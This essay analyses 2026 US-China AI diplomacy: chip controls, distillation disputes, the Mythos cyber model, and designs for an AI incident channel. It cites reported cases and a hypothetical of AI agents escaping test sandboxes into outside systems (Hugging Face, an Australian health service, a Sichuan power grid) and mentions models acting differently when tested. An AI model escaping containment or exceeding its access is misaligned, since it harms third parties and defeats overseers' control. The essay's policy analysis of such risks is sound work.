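Trump has treated the race as a reason for fewer rules. In September he expressed reluctance to add guardrails, which makes sense if they would bind only American companies. It is a less convincing objection to an agreement with China, since a delay that applied equally to both countries would leave the United States ahead. The objection is stronger if Trump expects China to cheat, a doubt that verification is meant to reduce.

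Bessent has recently distinguished between subjects that competition affects and those it does not. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said that keeping a human being involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition", AsiaOne reported. In the same interview, he called the American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. The two positions are compatible, because keeping a human being in the decision to launch a strike does not slow the training of new AI models. A general who feared losing a very fast battle might still object to the delay.

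Many analysts think that "race" misdescribes China's goals. According to Gul, the United States is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any intellectual task), while China cares more about putting AI to practical use throughout its economy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this partly to constraints on Chinese industry and partly to Beijing's policies. Ryan Hass, Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman also start from the two countries' different strategies in a Brookings discussion, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June 2026 that China's greatest advantage "was never about building the largest model". He pointed to its many factories and cost-conscious business owners, and expected the companies that install AI systems to earn more than those that build the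 models.

If Zhu's view reflects Chinese policy, the first game looks less dangerous. A government that mainly wants better factories gains little from building the most powerful model a few months early, so its payoff from rushing alone might be only 2 or 3. Washington could then be more confident that China would be cautious. The American belief that China is racing to win would add to the danger, because it would give the United States a reason to rush even though China wasn't rushing.

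There are good reasons not to accept this argument fully. Moonshot and Z.ai compare their models directly with the best American ones, so some Chinese companies are clearly racing, whatever the government's priorities. China's emphasis on practical uses also makes sense while chips are scarce, and it might change if the shortage ended. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that China's open models reinforce its industrial dominance. A country can therefore compete hard without trying to build the best model.

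Anthropic objects to the word "race" for a different reason. It considers the competition real, but says the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Anthropic expects a continuing contest over which models are best, who puts them to use at home and abroad, and which countries remain politically stable. This matters for safety because the scores in the first game depend on how permanent a victory would be. Governments can accept some caution if being second for a year does only temporary harm, but they will find caution much harder to justify if the harm is permanent.

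An emphasis on practical use also makes the dispute more about standards. China gains from having its models in as many factories and foreign ministries as possible, so it has a strong interest in rules that keep open models legal and easy to export. Beijing could resist an American proposal to restrict the most dangerous open-weight models even if it did not care about being first. In that case, reassuring Beijing that the US is being cautious would not help much. Beijing would want something in return, or a limit so high that it affected very few models.

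### The alarm over Mythos

The 2026 talks began after an American competitive success. In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could combine the software flaws it found into attacks without human help. Anthropic reports that Firefox's makers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Bessent called the model a "step function jump" and expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months.

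Competition can help bring about cooperation as well as obstruct it. An American company that wanted to stay ahead built Mythos, which showed both governments what criminals might soon be able to do. Chinese banks, like American ones, run on vulnerable software, and neither government wants criminals to shut its banks down. The timing supports this explanation better than either side's account of who was winning. The presidents agreed to a dialogue about a month after Mythos appeared. In the two years before that, neither the American lead nor American fear of China had produced one. Without Mythos, the presidents would still have met in Beijing, mainly to discuss trade, but AI might well not have been on the agenda.

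Alarm can lead to competition as well as cooperation. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". The analyst was worried about the United States rather than criminals, and someone with that fear might ask for talks but would probably also ask for a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. Semafor noted a New York Times report that Anthropic had refused to let a Chinese think tank use the model. The refusal was reasonable for a company that feared misuse or copying, but it left Chinese experts to judge the danger from American descriptions.

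American politicians also disagreed about talks with China. James Lankford, a Republican senator, told Semafor that the two countries needed a dialogue about the limits on AI, and the Democrat Andy Kim was open to the idea if he could see the details. Another Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought talks would probably involve intellectual property theft. The disagreement did not follow party lines, so a change of majority in Congress would not necessarily settle it.

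The two governments also had limited time to respond to the alarm. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by six or seven months on cyber tasks. If that lag held for Mythos Preview, anyone could download a comparable model by October or November 2026. As of mid-November, the two governments had still not said who would staff the incident channel.

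## Why do chip controls and model copying keep entering the safety talks?

In mid-November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, released another rule restricting China's access to advanced chips. The announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the AI dialogue for the United States. In May he told CNBC that he knew nothing about the latest chip licences, but by November Chinese officials could fairly see him as an author of the chip policy as well as the official seeking to exchange safety practices with them.

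Supporters of chip controls see them partly as a safety measure, because a China with fewer chips should build fewer very dangerous models. Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold back its economy, and treats their removal as a test of whether Washington is sincere about cooperation. The controls may also reduce safety work in China, since a developer short of chips has to choose between training its next model and testing the current one.

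### American controls at the end of 2026

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few, AsiaOne reported. He thought they were trying to develop their own chips and were "probably many years behind".

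Beijing has also discouraged such purchases. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Buying so little of what the controls allow is compatible with demanding an end to them. A government can want the right to buy the best chips without wanting to depend on second-rate ones from a supplier that Washington could cut off.

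Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in another country. A new US rule requires anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre to get a licence if they know the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule applies worldwide and took effect on 19 November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

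"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H200s. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips of about the same speed, nearly three times the limit. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips abroad to run a modest service or adapt an existing model, but would struggle to train a leading one. It cannot easily avoid the limit by renting 500 chips in each of two places, because data centres that work as a single system are counted together. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

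The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. The US government says smugglers are likely to send chips to China through these countries. The rule covers Singapore even though it had become a partner in "trusted" technology by signing the American-led San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, the date on the bureau's announcement.

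Congress may impose stricter chip controls. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had backed a group of stricter chip bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) presents the AI Overwatch Act as the most important of them. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Another, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check where exported chips are. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to restrict their sales of chipmaking equipment.

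The bills' supporters want to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing objected to that plan as early as July, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Congress had not passed the package by 4 December. If it does, Trump will find it much harder until the middle of 2028 to offer Beijing the chips it most wants.

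### China's own controls

On 16 October the Chinese commerce and science ministries proposed to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the main categories. China would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. It could require licences for models with at least two trillion parameters or with certain world-leading abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than two trillion parameters.

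The ministries left large exceptions. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and developer interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and exporters of open-source technology would have a simpler licensing procedure. The public consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register some transfers since the day the rules were proposed.

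The ministries said they wanted to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves, and to keep AI under human control, which are reasons an American safety official would recognise. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* presents the revision as routine and not directed at any country. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also spoke of stopping core technologies from leaving the country, now that China exports technology as well as importing it.

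Both motives are probably real, which makes the list hard for Washington to interpret. If China stopped a company from publishing the weights of its next very large model, criminals could not download it, and the United States would get a limit on open-weight models that its own negotiators might hesitate to request. But CAISI, the US testing office, would lose its easiest way of examining Chinese models. Chinese officials have the same difficulty interpreting American chip controls, which also protect against some dangers while weakening a competitor.

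### The evidence on copying

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Companies often do this with their own models. DeepSeek, for instance, used about 800,000 examples prepared with its large R1 model to teach much smaller models to reason. The dispute is over companies distilling a competitor's model, which American developers' terms of service forbid.

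OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this, and complained again to a House of Representatives committee in February 2026. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

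Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests, and information from other companies. It also said that MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Ordinary programmers might also switch quickly, but they would be unlikely to coordinate so closely.

Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies copied Claude is credible, but outsiders cannot verify much of it because only the companies hold the full records. Anthropic does not serve Chinese companies, so many ordinary Chinese users reach Claude through intermediaries, and an investigator could mistake some of their traffic for copying. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and used its findings to argue for chip controls. Even if all its figures are right, they do not show how much of a Chinese model's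 ability came from Claude.

The Chinese replies have not settled the matter. In material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although some of the web pages it used contained text written by OpenAI models. This is plausible, but it predates Anthropic's accusation. Others have pointed out that American companies trained their models on books and websites without asking the authors. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but MiniMax could still have copied Claude.

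The White House took up the complaint in April 2026. In a memo to federal agencies, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused organisations based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale. He promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate their defences, and look for ways to hold the copiers accountable. The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that China protected intellectual property and that the United States was suppressing Chinese companies without justification.

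Chip controls and model copying are hard to discuss separately because a company can use fewer chips if it trains its model on the outputs of a rival's, a technique called distillation. American officials who think distillation is widespread have another reason to tighten chip controls, and Chinese companies with fewer chips have another reason to distil. Anthropic also argues that copying is a safety risk because a copied model may acquire the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

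### Why a safety test can look like copying

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai wants to test whether an American model would help a criminal break into a hospital's network. Its testers would send the model thousands of difficult programming problems, reword those it refused, and ask it to explain its reasoning at each step. Someone trying to copy the model would do much the same. The American company could not easily tell the two apart from its records, and might block the testers' accounts.

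The results are sensitive as well, because the full transcripts that testers need are excellent training material when they show a strong model solving hard problems. OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning from customers since 2024, partly for competitive reasons. It would be unlikely to give a Chinese institute more access than its paying customers get.

The fear that testing could help someone copy a model is better founded for some tests than for others. ExploitBench, the public benchmark that both countries' testers have used, covers 41 software flaws, and CAISI's political test of DeepSeek had 190 questions. Nobody could copy much of a model from so few answers. DeepSeek, by comparison, used 800,000 examples to improve its small models. An automated search for ways past a model's safeguards is riskier because it may require very many attempts.

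Sharing test methods can also be dangerous. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, favours exchanging advice on how to organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave. But he thinks neither country should reveal the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data from models, or the specialised biological knowledge it feeds into them. He wants the US government to ask American developers what is safe to share, while remembering that they have commercial interests. That caution is sensible, because a company could call almost any embarrassing test result a trade secret.

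### Access to the strongest American models

China has had little access to the American models that caused the most alarm in 2026. Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that members could fix their software. By July the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings Institution, 2026).

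On 12 June the US government restricted access further by ordering Anthropic to keep foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 (a version with extra safeguards that had been on sale for three days) and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public altogether. A month later, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that the government had released Fable but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. PBS News reported that the government had lifted the restrictions by October. Anthropic's own ban on Chinese-owned companies is separate from the government's order.

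Chinese writers tend to see such limits as part of the same policy as the chip controls. The People's Daily warning about an "AI Iron Curtain", which grouped limits on cloud computing with chip controls, appeared in the same month as the order.

This suspicion is understandable, though the exclusion does less harm than it might seem. When a Glasswing member repairs a flaw in a widely used web browser, a bank in Shanghai gets the repair with its next browser update. The bank gets no such help with a payment system that Chinese engineers wrote for it. Giving the bank Mythos would help it find flaws in that system, but the model could also find flaws in American banks' software.

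China may be moving towards similar limits. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If both governments kept their best models at home, each would have to judge the other's most dangerous technology without access to it.

### Chips in return for safety

One proposed solution is to include chip controls in the talks. The United States would ease its controls, and in return China would promise stronger safety measures, such as testing models before release or restricting the most dangerous open-weight models.

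Singer thinks Washington should reject any such deal, as it did in 2024. He also considers a broad truce in the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. His alternative relies on Chinese institutions investing more in safety than they did at the time of the Geneva talks. An Anthropic co-founder found the Shanghai AI Laboratory's results on extreme risks similar to his own company's. If Beijing already fears these risks, Washington has less need to offer it concessions to act on them. Matt Sheehan, also at Carnegie, favours "parallel" action, in which neither country makes its safety work depend on a concession from the other.

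There are also practical objections to trading chips for safety promises. Washington could not easily recover chips after shipping them, while Beijing could quietly stop enforcing a promise that nobody could check. The chips would also help China build the kind of model that the agreement was supposed to make safer. And once safety measures could be exchanged for chips, Chinese officials might delay measures they would otherwise have taken, so that they could trade them.

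A defender of the bargain could point out that Washington already sells access to chips, since it lets China buy the H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Safety commitments would arguably be worth more to Americans than the money. Governments have made similar trades before. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and international inspections in return for relief from sanctions. But the United States left that agreement three years later, and Chinese negotiators would remember that.

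The defender could also propose renting the chips, which would avoid the problem of exporting chips that Washington cannot get back. Suppose a Chinese developer used 2,000 H200s in Malaysia under an American licence that required it to test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons and to publish the results. If the developer stopped testing, the data centre could end its access the same day. The developer would keep any model it had already trained, though, and Beijing would probably object to an American licence that regulated a Chinese company.

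On present evidence, the bargain looks unattractive to both governments. The small number of H200 orders suggests that Beijing would want much better chips in return for a serious commitment, and Congress is preparing to ban the sale of those better chips. China's commitments would also be hard to check. Singer's objection is therefore persuasive for now, but it would be weaker if the two countries found a reliable way to verify safety promises.

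### Can the dialogue leave these subjects out?

MacCarthy and Schonander advise the two governments to keep export controls, open-model policy and access to American models off the agenda. Officials would share methods for handling a short list of technical dangers, such as cyberattacks and faulty advice to the operators of critical infrastructure. The two sides could still discuss how to make open models more secure, but Washington should not press China to abandon them, because Beijing would see such pressure as a hidden attempt to weaken its companies and because the US government encourages open models at home.

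Their advice depends on keeping the dialogue modest. They do not want a negotiation, in which each side would have to give something up. A Chinese official who is asked only to explain how his institute tests whether a model will help someone make nerve gas has little reason to demand chips in return. If the Americans asked him to delay a Chinese model, he would naturally ask what China would get.

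MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, as saying that tighter export controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". He also hopes for agreements that would limit AI development to some extent in China and modestly in the United States. It is hard to see why Beijing would accept both tighter chip controls and a safety agreement that limited China more than the United States.

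China has resisted separating talks on shared dangers from other disputes before. In 2021 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, told the American climate envoy that cooperation on climate could not remain an oasis if the rest of the relationship was a desert. The following year Beijing suspended climate talks in protest at House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

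But four months after China suspended the nuclear talks, while its officials were still refusing to meet, Xi agreed with Biden in Lima that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China's record suggests that disputes over chips are more likely to disrupt regular technical work than to prevent statements by the presidents.

### The test in November 2026

The events around the Shenzhen summit put the separation to an unplanned test.

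| Date | Chips | AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November | | Bessent says he expects an exchange of best practices |
| 15–16 November | Washington releases the rule on remote access | |
| 17 November | Beijing condemns the rule | |
| 19 November | The rule takes effect | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 20 November | Bessent says remote access "has been curtailed" | Bessent says the presidents agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions |

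In Beijing's first response, the Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and said it went against the two countries' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither statement, as reported, mentioned the AI dialogue.

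Two days later Xi and Trump talked for an hour and were conspicuously friendly, even though the atmosphere was difficult because Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The September summit had followed a similar pattern, launching the AI dialogue but leaving the competition over technology unresolved (ChinaFile, *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit*, 2026).

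This is some evidence that a chip dispute need not stop the presidents from discussing AI safety, but it is weak because the result was modest. Only the American side has described the understanding on military AI. Xi also had reasons unrelated to AI to keep the meeting friendly, since he was hosting a regional summit and the two countries had not finished negotiating over tariffs.

Suppose an observer initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the subjects were separable. A friendly statement on AI might have had a 90 per cent chance if they were, and still a 60 per cent chance if they weren't, because such statements are easy to make. Seeing the statement should then raise the observer's confidence that the subjects are separable to only 60 per cent. A detailed exchange between technical officials would be more informative. If it had a 50 per cent chance with separable subjects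 and a 10 per cent chance otherwise, seeing one should raise the observer's confidence from 50 to 83 per cent.

Neither government has announced that the exchange due in November took place, but the chip rule may have had nothing to do with that.

Beijing may yet respond to the rule. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip restrictions to test how far relations could improve. The trade truce expires on 10 January, and the first data centres will need licences for their Chinese customers about five weeks later. If technical officials from both countries hold a working session on AI safety between those dates, it will be stronger evidence than the summit was that the two governments can keep chips out of the talks.

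## What joint safety work is possible while standards and values differ?

American and Chinese technical officials could do useful work this winter without first agreeing about political content or chips. Warning each other of accidents would be easiest. They could also exchange test methods, do research together, make similar promises separately, or accept limits that the other country can inspect. As they moved down that list, each government would have to reveal more of its technology or rely more on the other's word.

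| Kind of work | What a dishonest rival could do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of incidents | Hide an accident or ignore a call | Both governments have agreed to set up a channel |
| Exchanging test methods | Use the methods to improve its own models | Washington expects an exchange, but neither side has announced one |
| Joint research | Steal results or plant a hidden flaw | Academics work together, but the governments have announced no joint project |
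| Parallel commitments | Make the promise and break it | The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons |
| Verified limits | Keep chips or laboratories out of inspectors' sight | None |

### The incident channel, step by step

Suppose a company in San Francisco is testing an AI agent. The agent needs engineering data and gets onto the internet through a gap in its closed test environment. It breaks into the computers of a power company in Sichuan that holds similar data, and parts of the grid begin to fail. Nobody in the US government knows about the test, and the engineers in Sichuan see only an attack from American servers.

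Milder versions of this have already happened. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) mentions a reported case in which an OpenAI agent under test escaped into systems at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it.

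Soon after the May summit, Elmgren and Koh published a provisional design for an incident channel in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Godek and Elmgren propose a wider dialogue around that channel in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. The two governments have published much less.

| Step | Expert proposal | What the governments have settled in public |
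|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | A sudden event in which an AI system endangers life or property and which needs an urgent, large-scale response | Nothing beyond the words "AI incidents" or "SI incidents" |
| Who reports | A government, voluntarily | Nothing jointly; Bessent expects each government to report on its own country's models |
| Who receives | The State Department with CAISI; the Chinese Foreign Ministry with the internet regulator | Nothing |
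| What they disclose | Technical facts about the incident | Nothing |
| What follows | Consultation and a review | Nothing |

The attack in Sichuan would easily meet Elmgren and Koh's definition, while the Australian case probably would not. Yet Beijing would certainly want to hear about an American model inside its health ministry's computers, even if the model had changed nothing. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats, a phrase either government could interpret very broadly. Twenty agreed examples, including some that don't count, would help a duty officer more than a longer definition.

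The company then has to notice the escape, admit it and tell the federal government. No general federal law sets a deadline for doing so, and California's rule requires companies to report to state officials. Elmgren and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but would start the channel anyway because the risks are growing quickly. That seems right, although the federal government could use the channel only for escapes it had been told about.

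Each government also needs to be able to use the channel to send warnings and questions about the other country's models, as well as to report on its own. If a gang in Brazil downloads a Chinese open-weight model and uses it against a hospital in Texas, the Chinese developer may know nothing about the attack, and the American government would probably learn of it first.

A channel for urgent messages needs staff available at all hours to receive them. So far, trade negotiators have run the AI talks. China's Commerce Ministry said the September exchange took place under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The negotiators' staff know each other, but they are unlikely to have technical experts on duty at night or on weekends. Elmgren and Koh prefer the State Department, partly because it already runs the American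 end of a nuclear warning centre, and CAISI, because it deals regularly with the AI companies. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry is the natural counterpart but lacks technical expertise, so Elmgren and Koh also consider letting the internet regulator lead.

For the Sichuan attack, a useful first message would give the time of the escape, the addresses of the servers, the accounts the agent has stolen and a way to shut it down. It would not need to include the model's weights or the company's test questions. Deciding whether to disclose the software flaw that the agent exploited would be harder. Chinese engineers would need to know about the flaw to protect the grid, but Chinese intelligence could use it against American companies that had not yet fixed their systems. Beijing would have a similar reason not to say exactly which parts of its grid had failed.

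Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the message. Suppose its officials initially see a 20 per cent chance that the attack is an accident. They think Washington would report a real accident nine times out of ten, but would also pass off a deliberate attack as an accident three times out of ten. If Washington only said that the attack was an accident, their estimate would rise to just 43 per cent. If Washington also sent the means to shut the agent down, which they think it might do after one deliberate attack in twenty, the estimate would rise to 82 per cent. Sharing detailed technical information would therefore help to prevent retaliation as well as to stop the damage.

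After an incident, the two sides could compare records and work out what went wrong. Godek and Elmgren want a standing procedure for such reviews. Elmgren and Koh would impose no enforceable duties, and they would exclude from the channel both disputes about blame and attacks that one government clearly attributes to the other. Chinese state-media commentary has proposed penalties, which might make a government report more often but would also give it a reason to argue that nothing reportable had happened.

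### Would anyone answer?

The United States and China already have emergency hotlines, but these have a poor record. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. The defence ministries' telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and the agent in Sichuan could do most of its damage in that time.

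Many Americans think the silence meant that Chinese officials had decided not to talk. If so, better equipment would not have helped. But an AI warning would give those officials a stronger reason to answer. In 2001 the American caller could tell Beijing little that would reduce the harm, but the caller in the Sichuan case could tell Chinese engineers how to stop it. The reason to answer is weaker when the country that was harmed calls to ask whether the other is responsible, because an official with no approved answer may prefer not to pick up.

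Elmgren and Koh therefore want the two sides to use the channel routinely, even when nothing is wrong, and to keep it in civilian hands. Godek and Elmgren take their model from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. They see it as evidence that the two countries can sustain regular, narrow talks. The evidence is mixed, because Beijing cancelled those meetings, along with the climate talks, over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. The military meetings resumed only in 2024.

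### What the Cold War agreements did

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June the two governments agreed to connect Washington and Moscow directly. The line carried written messages, which leave less room for mistranslation than a telephone call and give the reader time to think. Operators tested it every hour. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship's aid, so that Soviet commanders would not think the aircraft were joining the Arab-Israeli war.

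The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 set rules for how American and Soviet ships and aircraft behaved near each other, but did not limit the size of either fleet. Warships from the two sides had been following each other closely, sometimes colliding, and aircraft had flown low over ships' decks. The navies agreed to keep clear of each other, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and to give notice of dangerous exercises. They exchanged information about incidents through naval attachés and met every year to review them, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

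Neither agreement required the two countries to agree about democracy, property or religion. Each government feared an accident that its commanders could not prevent alone, and a narrow procedure could reduce the danger. This is good evidence that rivals can cooperate on safety without first settling their differences over values.

The navies' experience is weaker evidence that an AI channel would work. A warship flies a flag and its captain answers to an admiral, whereas an escaped AI agent may be running on rented servers in a third country. The American and Chinese governments also don't own most of the models they would be discussing. The navies could build on existing international rules for avoiding collisions, so both knew roughly what "too close" meant, but no such rules exist for AI agents. Governments would also have less time to respond. American and Chinese security experts warned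 in September that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, considers another model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, and warns against repeating their limitations. The centres work around the clock and have mostly carried routine notices, such as advance warning of missile tests. This routine is worth copying because staff who exchange messages every week will find it easier to send an alarming one. But governments can give notice of missile tests because they plan them, and they can't give advance notice of an AI agent escaping. An AI channel would therefore need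 other routine messages, perhaps reports of minor accidents or newly repaired software flaws.

### Which research is safe to share?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses four kinds of work against four risks of cooperating with a rival. Cooperation might advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about some other technology, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm.

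| Area | Example | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Confirming how much computing power a company used for training | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security; a partner builds in a secret way to fake compliance |
| Protocols | Agreeing on a definition of an AI incident | A country steers the text towards its own interests |
| Infrastructure | Sharing test software or a computing cluster | A partner uses it to build stronger models or hides a back door in it |
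| Evaluations | Measuring how well a model can carry out a cyberattack | A partner learns how to get more out of its own models, or learns secrets from the test |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification methods and protocols easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though they did not advise rivals to avoid the harder two. Protocols mostly record what all parties already know, so they reveal little. Evaluations can reveal more than they seem to. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks. The same prompt that helps a tester find out how dangerous a model is could also help a developer improve a product.

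Bucknall and colleagues ranked the areas only by risk and did not try to compare their benefits. Two governments could therefore cooperate safely on something of little use. The ranking also fits poorly with official plans, because Bessent wants to exchange methods for testing advanced models, which is in one of the harder areas.

The suggestion to concentrate on less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased output, would suit Britain and Japan better than the United States and China. Testing for bias does not involve military secrets, but American and Chinese rules conflict most over bias. Testing whether a model will help someone make nerve gas causes much less political disagreement but involves more dangerous knowledge, so officials will have trouble finding tests that are neither secret nor political.

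Research on the reliability of testing is a promising exception. Scientists from both countries could study how to tell whether a model has seen the test questions before, or whether it behaves differently because it recognises a test. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested working on this at a Brookings discussion in October. He also suggested work on sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agent in San Francisco. Better sandboxes could help a rival develop agents more confidently, but they would do little to make those agents more capable.

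Joint work on protocols carries little risk of espionage, but it is also where each country would most like its own text adopted. Bucknall and colleagues warn that countries and companies use international standards to advance their interests, and that politics can damage the science. A common form for reporting incidents would probably be less vulnerable to these pressures than a general statement of best practices, because each side needs to be able to read the other's reports.

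A leading country can also give a safety technique away. Bucknall and colleagues note that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how American warheads worked. An American laboratory with a reliable way to stop AI agents from copying themselves might share it in the same way, and the United States would be safer if Chinese developers used it.

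Scientists are closer to cooperating than officials are. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main foreign partner of American authors on AI safety. But Xiao says that researchers now have few chances to meet directly, and that they need to know a technical discussion won't lead to a visa refusal later. She suggests meeting online or in a third country.

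### Three proposals for the dialogue

Writing for Carnegie in May 2026, Singer proposes starting with tests for extreme risks, which he compares to the crash tests cars undergo before sale. His plan is the narrowest of the three, even without counting his proposed limits on sharing prompts and biological knowledge.

In July MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, proposed regular contact between specialists in the two governments. The specialists would discuss how to test for risks and how to reduce them, including ways of keeping models inside safe environments. Senior officials would also attend, to keep politics from displacing the technical subject, as it had in Geneva. The two sides might eventually discuss red lines, but only after a gradual process had restored some trust. MacCarthy and Schonander take the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as their model,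 because each president thought such control was sensible whatever the other did.

MacCarthy and Schonander were too cautious about crisis management. They thought it unreasonable to expect the next phase to produce the mechanism that the industry analyst Paul Triolo had suggested, in which the governments would define red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. Two months later the governments agreed on an incident channel but announced no red lines.

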